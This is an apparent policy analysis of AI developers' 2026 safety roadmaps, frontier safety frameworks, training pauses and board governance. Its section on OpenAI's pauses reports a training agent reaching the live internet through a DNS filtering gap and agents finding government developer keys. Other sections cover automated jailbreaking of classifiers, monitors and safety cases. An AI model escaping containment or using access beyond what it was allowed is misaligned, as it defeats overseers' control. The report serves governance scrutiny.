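| Uphold Claude's constitution | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Oct 2026 | 10 July: later start for the deadline to update the public text | Retired on 19 October; no dated replacement |
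| Automated red-teaming | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | None | Complete on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | None | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" in AI development | Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | None | Open |
| Level up security across the board | Feb 2026 | 1 Jul 2027 | 19 October: extra goals for data centres and platforms | Open |
| Mock secure research environment, phase 1 | 2 Apr 2026 | 15 May 2026 | 5 May: new target of 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
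| Prototype of provable inference | 2 Apr 2026 | 30 Sep 2026 | 19 October: new name, "inference verification" | "Broadly achieved" |
| Proposal on embedded evaluators | 19 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | None | Open |
| Framework on the pace of AI development | 19 Oct 2026 | 15 Jan 2027 | None | Open |

Anthropic logs even small corrections to its roadmap. In the 5 May version, Anthropic (2026) gave two different dates, 15 September and 30 September, for the new mock research environment target. It corrected the error in July and recorded the change.

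No goal is marked "missed". Some of the hardest goals are not yet due, and the outcomes of those that have come due depend a good deal on how Anthropic described and judged them.

### Red-teaming, three months early

Companies red-team their systems by attacking them to find weaknesses. Hundreds of people had already taken part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays those who find serious jailbreaks. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all of those people combined. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027, because progress on this research problem might be hard to predict.

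The attacks targeted classifiers, separate AI models that check Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. Anthropic took eight questions from bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. It tried its automated system on each question against three generations of classifiers and compared the results with the best human submissions. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

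This is the best evidence for any of the completed goals, because the comparison could have had the opposite result. Beating the best person on every question is also much harder than beating a typical participant.

But Anthropic tested less than it had planned. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the published result covers only biological ones. Anthropic had also promised to judge whether its findings were more substantial than the bounty's "in aggregate", but comparing the best attacks doesn't show whether the system found as many different weaknesses as the participants did. Anthropic also didn't explain in its update who scored the attacks or whether the best ones got past the classifiers completely. It plans to publish a longer account.

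Anthropic originally set this goal to stay ahead of attackers with far more resources than bounty hunters, including large state-backed teams. Beating the bounty hunters is a step towards that, but the roadmap no longer has a goal for getting ahead of the stronger attackers. The policy commits Anthropic to setting new goals as it achieves old ones. In October, Anthropic added goals on security and policy, but none on safeguards.

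### The security moonshots

The moonshots were meant to explore unusual ways of protecting Anthropic from the world's best-resourced attackers. The first goal was to choose and begin one to three projects by April. Candidates included a vetting programme for staff in high-risk roles and a system in which even researchers could use models only through a controlled interface, but Anthropic chose two other projects.

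One item in the roadmap was a mock secure research environment, a very small simulation of how the company would work under extreme security. It would have isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and equally strict physical security. Phase 1, due by 15 May, required an inventory of the parts it would need and a first analysis of costs and timelines.

Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. It said it wanted the same people to work on improving ordinary security, which it expected to benefit safety more. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which powerful AI might arrive.

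In October it said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. Staff had made the inventory and started using some of the controls. They had also gone beyond the phase 1 requirements by building prototype environments and running real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. But they "did not focus on" the physical controls, "in favor of other work".

The project as a whole included physical security, but the dated test covered only the inventory and the analysis, so whether this counts as success depends on which part of the goal is meant. Anthropic seems to have met the dated test, though it hasn't published the inventory or the costs. It has also become more optimistic about isolation, at least for part of its work, and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

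The other project addressed a subtler attack, in which someone alters a model after training to sabotage Anthropic's work or make the model serve the attacker's goals. Staff set out to build a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that anyone checking them can tell which weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, produced them. The prototype now checks outputs in Anthropic's live systems. Staff began signing all internal traffic of this kind while building it, and this has already revealed one rare, harmless fault.

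Anthropic says it "broadly achieved" this goal "in full", although "broadly" suggests less than full completion. In the same update, it changed the project's name to "inference verification". It explained that it wanted high assurance, which it could reach in several ways, and that "provable" suggested too narrow a method. The explanation is reasonable, but an adviser would want to know whether the prototype meets the original standard of proof or only the new one.

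Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute", but it accepts changes that reflect new priorities. The two can look the same to outsiders, because a team that is behind schedule will often find that other work has become more urgent. Only someone who knows how the team was doing before the change could tell the real reason for it.

### The retired alignment goal

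Anthropic's only dated alignment goal was to make sure by 1 October 2026 that it was training and testing its models in line with Claude's constitution. In that document, the company explains what kind of entity it wants Claude to be and what principles Claude should follow.

Under this goal, Anthropic would keep the public constitution up to date and check a representative sample of its later-stage training data for serious conflicts with the constitution. It would assess how its models behaved, partly through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It would also test its own arguments that the models were aligned, probably by checking whether its methods could catch models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

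On 19 October Anthropic reported on each part and retired the goal. It had kept the constitution up to date and used interpretability evidence in all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about individual models. It had tested its alignment arguments, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It no longer routinely ran the check on training data, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

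By that account, Anthropic did most of what it had planned. The testing fell short, even though the company had expressed high confidence in every part of its plans for assessing models that did not depend on interpretability, which seems to include most of this testing. The interpretability work, about which it had been less confident, went well.

A check may find nothing because the data has no serious problems or because the check can't detect them. Anthropic had designed this one to look for conflicts "in ways that Claude itself can detect", so it could miss any problem that Claude did not recognise, or recognised and did not report. Dropping the check may still be a sensible use of people's time, but evidence that it caught conflicts planted on purpose would be a better reason to stop.

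Anthropic says it is reflecting on which alignment goals are most effective and will publish more about its thinking. For now, alignment is the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a dated goal. The roadmap also no longer includes Anthropic's plan to extend the oversight of training data to all models in high-stakes use, including models used only inside the company.

The remaining promise is to update the public constitution within 90 days. In February, the 90 days began when Anthropic made a relevant change internally. Since July, they have begun when it deploys a model trained on the changed text, either internally or publicly. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it lets the company train a model on a new constitution for some time before the 90 days begin.

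### What an outside reader can check

The public results are the easiest to judge. Anyone can read the proposals for policymakers and decide whether they are ambitious. Dates are also easy to check, and the archive makes it easy to check changes in wording. For the data retention report, the research environment and most of the red-teaming comparison, outsiders have only Anthropic's description.

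GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, pointed out in March 2026 that Anthropic "sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides what to redact", which it described as the company "grading its own homework". GovAI still thought the roadmap was valuable because near-term goals make it easier to assess whether Anthropic's larger plans are realistic.

The roadmap is also fairly easy to change. Anthropic requires board approval, after consultation with the trust, for changes to the safety policy, but it sets no such requirement for the roadmap. Management can move a date or retire a goal, and the trustees will see the new version.

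Anthropic's risk reports must discuss missed goals and changes to the roadmap. The August 2026 report predates the October changes, so a later report will have to explain the retired alignment goal. The trust could then request an outside review of that explanation. As of August, it had not requested a review of any report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

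Readers can also compare the roadmap with Anthropic's policy, which now sets a different threshold. In the roadmap, Anthropic says it will extend its protections once models could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In May 2026 it changed the corresponding threshold in the policy to require that a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, but it left the older wording in the roadmap.

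The difference matters because Anthropic said in August, according to The Next Web, that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The company may be close to the point where it promised to do more under the roadmap's wording, but it is further from that point under the policy's. An adviser with both documents could ask which one Anthropic is following.

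### Automated research by early 2027

Whether Anthropic's protections are adequate depends on what its models can do, but the roadmap leaves out capability research and dates a future capability only once. Anthropic believes it is plausible that, "as soon as early 2027", its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. It expects to have achieved most of its goals by then.

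In the policy, Anthropic lists several of the roadmap's goals as its planned response to automated research. It will consider the threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The Next Web reported that in August Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic also said that its clearest tests no longer measured gains in capability, so it may have difficulty telling when it has reached the threshold.

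Two of the goals Anthropic wants to reach before automated research arrives are due on 1 January 2027. One is a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with suspected cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products. The other, "eyes on everything", is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI models. If automated research arrived early in 2027, both systems would still be new, and any delay could leave them unfinished.

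Levelling up security isn't due until July 2027, and Anthropic doesn't list it among the things it expects to have finished by the time research is automated. Yet Anthropic considered this work important enough to delay a moonshot for it. The list does include systematic alignment audits, even though the dated goal for them has been removed. The policy also still includes them in the planned response, but according to a footnote, the column they appear in only summarises plans made elsewhere. An outsider can't tell how firm the plan for these audits now is.

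Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, raised a more basic objection when he wrote about the new policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He agreed that the planned protections were needed and would help against misuse, stolen models and bad behaviour that is already present. But he thought the main danger of automated research was that capabilities could improve very rapidly, until AI suddenly outsmarted the people in charge of it, and he did not see how the planned measures would prevent that.

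In October Anthropic partly accepted the point when it announced a goal on the pace of AI development. It said that automated research could advance faster than safety measures and that speed itself could become an important risk. But no goal on the roadmap limits the company's own speed. Anthropic can meet this one by proposing options for policymakers or by explaining why it decided not to publish a proposal.

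### Goals or commitments

Anthropic describes the targets as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Karnofsky argues, based on experience with the earlier policy, that this makes them more useful.

That policy based its requirements on what would keep risk low, whether or not anyone could achieve it. People generally understood its higher levels to require protection against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic. The requirement did not make staff work more urgently. They could either try long shots that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope they wouldn't need to meet the standard soon.

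The penalty also gave people at the company a strong motive to find that a model hadn't crossed one of those thresholds, because finding that it had could have been extremely damaging for Anthropic. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, but he doesn't think it led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky thinks a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner gets a better time by trying for a personal record than for a world record. Staff drawing up the roadmap asked who would need to be involved in each goal and whether those people thought it feasible. They also asked what might make them regret promising it. The goal of levelling up security reflects such a regret. The old policy concentrated effort on stopping the theft of model weights, and Karnofsky worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements.

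If Anthropic misses a goal, Karnofsky expects public embarrassment, annoyed executives and worse performance reviews for the staff responsible. He concedes that these are weaker incentives than having to stop training new models. He also says he can't be confident that the roadmap will work.

Mowshowitz does not find this reassuring. "This is a plan of action, not a set of commitments. Plan accordingly," he wrote. He accepts that a company can have both firm commitments and aspirations, but he thinks this works only if some of the commitments really are firm. Because Anthropic can change both the policy and the roadmap, he thinks outsiders have to trust the company. He found the roadmap mostly very high-level, with some good details.

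After this change, people who relied on the old policy have some reason to discount the new goals. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees repeatedly saying that the old policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it. That is one person's recollection, but Karnofsky says Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

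Mowshowitz has since changed his mind about the risk reports, another part of the new policy. He had been sceptical of them, but after reading the August edition he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong, and that Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. This gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company is more candid when a bad finding doesn't automatically trigger a penalty, but it is not evidence that companies meet their goals when there is no penalty for missing them.

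The roadmap's record on that question is mixed. In May, two goals needed the same people, and Anthropic moved those people from one security project to another, which is at least consistent with its claim to pursue the greatest safety benefit. The alignment goal was less demanding, as Anthropic said when setting it that its existing practices were "already fairly similar", but the company still did less testing than it intended.

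Outsiders can't see whether safety work lost people to commercial projects. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its goals. That would address the problem more directly than another target date would. OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its computing power shows that such a commitment would need careful wording, with an amount, a schedule and a definition of which work counts.

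### The next deadlines, and other labs

As of late November, Anthropic had logged no changes to its roadmap after 19 October. Its next deadline is 15 December 2026, for a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators. The proposal is to cover who pays the evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Anthropic plans to draw on its own experience, which will be short because it set the goal only four days after announcing that METR's team had started work inside the company.

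The framework on the pace of AI development is due a month later, on 15 January 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), has already published some of his thinking on the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

The roadmap's second purpose is to set an example, which depends on whether other companies follow it. OpenAI also publishes dated goals, but its best-known current ones, an automated research intern and then a full automated researcher, are capability goals. Its closest equivalent on safety was the four-year target of its former Superalignment team.

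In March GovAI hoped that other companies would adopt roadmaps and risk reports, but worried that they would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. Karnofsky acknowledges that the policy's text would not stop a company from publishing a perfunctory roadmap. He is counting on outsiders to compare roadmaps and put pressure on companies with worse ones. The roadmaps companies have promised under a White House accord may give outsiders more to compare.

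## How written plans limit research

Anthropic could meet every goal on its safety roadmap without slowing its capability research. Limits on research come from safety frameworks, which usually require a company to have certain protections in place before it goes further with a model that reaches a certain level of ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the strict version, in which a company commits to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the protections are ready.

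OpenAI had to apply a condition like this in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of ability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human direction.

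Such conditions leave a lot to judgment. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

### Three companies' rules

The table compares the main rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind column describes the third version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
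|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | Any of four thresholds: known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, new kinds, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | A High or Critical level of ability | A "critical capability level" in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and trust must also approve | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | The company's own governance bodies |
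| What work it affects | Mainly protections for models in use, and reporting; no threshold automatically stops training | Release at High; development as well at Critical | Release; for AI research abilities, large-scale internal use as well |

OpenAI's rule for Critical models applies earliest because it covers models still in development, but people inside the company make the decision. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the safeguards and, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

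Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is unusual because it depends on a model's role as well as its ability. It applies when people rely heavily on an AI system that has wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For now, Anthropic thinks this mostly concerns AI companies' own models, which could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. A company could therefore cross the threshold by giving an existing model more responsibility.

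### Doubling the pace of AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the hardest of the four to apply. Its test for doubling the pace of AI progress is harder to define precisely than its test for replacing research staff, which at least limits the cost to five times that of the staff.

Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean making as much progress in one year as in two normal years. Its example uses effective scale, which combines growth in computing power and in efficiency, meaning how much a developer gets out of the same computing power. If each grows 3-fold in a normal year, effective scale grows 9-fold (3 × 3) in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. Doubling the pace therefore means growing about 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold, because each year's growth multiplies the previous year's.

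This test is demanding because AI researchers can find more efficient methods, but they can't build data centres much faster just by having better ideas. If computing power still grows only 3-fold, efficiency has to grow 27-fold in one year for the total to reach 81-fold, and gains that large normally take three years.

| Efficiency research in one year | Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective scale | Overall pace |
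|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | Normal |
| Twice the normal pace | 3-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 times normal |
| Three times the normal pace | 3-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold | Twice normal |

Doubling the pace of progress is also different from doubling researchers' productivity. A researcher who designs twice as many experiments may still have to wait for the computing power to run them. In February 2026, Anthropic described the threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this could refer to productivity, so the company clarified it in April.

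To measure the pace, Anthropic compares current progress with two baselines: the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. But AI has been contributing to research for some time, so the last period without much AI help is getting further away and less useful for comparison. Anthropic must also separate the effect of automation from the effects of hiring more people and buying more chips.

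In a July revision, Anthropic addressed another problem with the threshold it intends to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If researchers were running out of easy improvements, effective scale might grow only 3-fold in a year without AI, but 9-fold, as usual, with it. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with no AI, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

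In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic changed its assessment in documents for investors in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company first told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in a published document on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

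As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. But some of the policy's duties, including the strictest rule on outside review, depend on a particular model having crossed the threshold, so a finding about future models leaves it unclear when those duties begin.

### From conditions to recommendations

Nine months earlier, the same finding could have led to a much more serious consequence, a pause by Anthropic. Anthropic described version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its protections kept the risk acceptable. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, groups of protections that became stricter as models became more capable. If Anthropic could not put the next level's protections in place in time, it would pause.

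The commitment always had an exception, though. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 extended the exception to any case where another developer had crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have put significant effort into arguing for government action.

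Version 3, in February 2026, replaced this system with three sets of statements.

Anthropic first describes what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. For example, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including filters on inputs and outputs, for models that could help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.

The second set is its recommendations for the whole industry. At the automated research threshold, these call for a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model. This would probably require the RAND SL4 security standard. Anthropic had previously treated such security as something it would have to achieve itself.

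Finally, some commitments depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay when it has a clear lead or when all its rivals have strong protections. It also says it will make a significant effort to match any competitor's much better protection if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do this.

According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy started with strict protections, which the company could lower if competitors had weaker ones. The new policy starts with weaker requirements, which Anthropic strengthens if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. GovAI also says it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to do even what it now promises unconditionally.

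The rewrite also removed a lower threshold for automated research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. The company therefore dropped the requirement just as it was finding it hard to show that the requirement didn't apply. It did not stop explaining itself, since it had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models.

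### The argument over version 3

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which a careful developer's pause could backfire if others carried on. Karnofsky adds that a company may be unable to show that a risk is low long before anyone can show that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that other people would see a company that paused in this situation as raising a false alarm, and that some competitors would use the pause to catch up. He does not rule out a unilateral pause to raise the alarm in other circumstances, but he does not want the company to commit to one in advance.

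GovAI was initially quite negative about Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause, but came to see the change more favourably. It thought Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. GovAI preferred the third option, partly because it had never thought a pause very likely.

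But GovAI also thought Anthropic was giving something up, because a real pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously and might have led others to act. Reporting that the risk is too high and then defending the decision to go ahead would have much less effect. GovAI added that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation. Amodei's November proposals for legislation partly do this.

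Critics who had treated the old policy as a promise, among them Zvi Mowshowitz, doubted that they could rely on the new one. November's finding partly supports both sides. Karnofsky had argued that the threat of a pause pressured staff to conclude that their models were below the thresholds, and within nine months of removing that threat, Anthropic announced that it had met the most important threshold. However, the announcement came in a securities filing, where a company has legal reasons to be candid, and the finding did not by itself require Anthropic to stop training anything.

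### What a risk report must contain

Under version 3, Anthropic relies less on fixed conditions and more on having to explain its decisions, mainly in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months.

In each report, Anthropic must say which threats it considered and how it chose them. It must give evidence about what each model can do and how it behaves, describe the protections in place, and assess the remaining risk. It must also say whether it believes it has crossed any of the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching recommendations for the industry. The report ends with an overall judgment of the risk, an explanation of whether the benefits justify it, and plans for monitoring and reducing it.

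If Anthropic has used a risky new model internally since its last report, it must also explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still seems reasonable. It must disclose any important departure, even a temporary one, from the protections it described in that report.

The Next Web reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months, and that it had downgraded its own verdict from February. The disclosure let readers correct their beliefs about the company's protections, but it could not limit the work already done without the filters.

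Anthropic must publish a separate analysis, rather than wait for its next report, when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For a model in internal use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already covered.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lays out this reasoning in detail, basing its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Another is that if they did, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The second claim is much weaker, so the argument depends heavily on the first. A reader who doubts that Anthropic could detect such misalignment can see that the first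 claim is the one to question. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument, which is useful for catching mistakes but is hardly independent.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, instead dates the company's first halt to July and says it followed the disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face.

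The company's leaders seem to have made this decision themselves in response to the incident. OpenAI did not rate Astra as Critical until 1 September, so the rule for Critical models did not yet clearly apply. But OpenAI had already warned that Astra might reach that level, and the warning may have influenced the decision.

The second pause also began with a failure of containment. On 20 September an agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web and was meant to stay off the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into network locations. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, until it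 had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October.

Condon gives more weight to other incidents in his report. He writes that the decision to halt development came a few hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that it was reviewing unexpected behaviour by its agents on US government websites over the summer. In one case, agents had found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. OpenAI told Condon's news agency, the Associated Press, that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

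This pause came closer than the year's others to following from a written condition. OpenAI had a safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, OpenAI no longer had a sound argument for continuing that run. The company separately decided to extend the pause to its other top models, and its explanation relied on the failed safety case rather than a capability threshold.

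### Safety cases and staged reviews

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for such arguments, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases an aspiration. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI thinks it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

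A safety case has an important advantage over a capability threshold because its assumptions can be easier to check. People can disagree for months about whether a model has doubled the pace of research, but it is much easier to establish whether an agent has reached the internet. If the company has written down that its safety argument depends on the agent not reaching the internet, everyone knows in advance that the company should stop if it does. But the company still has to identify the right assumptions, and a failure it didn't anticipate may not contradict any of them.

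In November, OpenAI set out how its safeguards change as a model moves towards release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the process into three stages, with a review before a model moves from one to the next:

- **Research.** OpenAI contains models in isolated environments and trains frontier models without live internet access.
- **Internal deployment.** Staff can use the model, while OpenAI tests its alignment and closely monitors its behaviour.
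- **External deployment.** OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

During research, monitoring automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*. The automatic stop comes closest to a limit that works without anyone's judgment, but moving to the next stage still depends on a review by OpenAI.

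### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest phase of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time, so it postponed the work by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

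This was an executive judgment. Anthropic had set itself a condition that does not appear in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it had not revised since July, so readers of the policy will not be able to tell in January whether the company has met it. The closest thing in the policy is the promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead. A clear lead would be hard to achieve if, as Amodei wrote, leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

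He gave the same fact as a reason to consider six weeks "very substantial". The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six weeks would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the delay. The delay is so small largely because Anthropic's other research continues. By January its researchers may have better methods for the postponed run, which would recover some of the lost time.

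A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised another doubt, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its computing power for their later training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably speak out if such a public claim were false. The delay may still serve Anthropic's stated purpose even if it barely affects the wider race, because a company can improve its security a good deal in six weeks.

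Amodei also announced a rule that targets automated research more directly. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Lifland estimates that following the rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

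These waiting periods don't require anyone to decide how dangerous a model is, which is the main difficulty with capability thresholds. Someone must still decide which models advance the frontier, but that is much easier.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day waiting period absurdly short. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first call for a slowdown to braking to 50 km/h. After reading the new offer, he changed the 50 to 85. Even if reaching the most dangerous level took six more model generations, which he considers optimistic, the waiting periods would total only 12 weeks.

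Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. They would also rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research than block a model until its safety has caught up. Regulators could check such a limit by measuring computing power, without first deciding whether a company's safety argument was good enough.

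## Boards and trusts with formal power

Anthropic's chief executive announced the six-week delay to pretraining, and OpenAI's leaders seem to have ordered the company's first pause themselves. Each company also has a body outside management with some power to force such decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors but has little direct say over research. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee doesn't choose directors, but it can stop the company from releasing a model.

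### How the trust controls Anthropic's board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets its power from Class T shares, which carry votes but no claim on profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trustees could at first elect one of the company's five directors. That number would rise to two and then to three, a majority, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones.

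The trust did not get its majority until 2026, and soon lost it. Kingston, a business ethics professor, worked out the sequence from public announcements. On 14 April Anthropic said directors appointed by the trust now made up most of the board. On 22 May one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned.

The trust had still not replaced him in October, when the LessWrong contributor loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who had chosen each director. The trust had chosen three, common shareholders had chosen two (Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president), and preferred shareholders had chosen one. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so he would have won a vote that set the trust's three directors against the other three. The trustees could have prevented this by filling their empty seat.

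Anthropic changed the arrangement when it sold shares to the public in November. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust still elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

One of the trust's four seats is an exception. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this "designated" seat and put the question to an employee vote. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. On a board of seven, the trust fills three seats without this check and the founders can fill three, so the majority depends on the designated seat.

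Daniela Amodei sits on Anthropic's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. The trust's power therefore lets an executive join the committee that can challenge the trust. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees may well care more about safety than outside investors do, but they work for the executives the trust is supposed to check.

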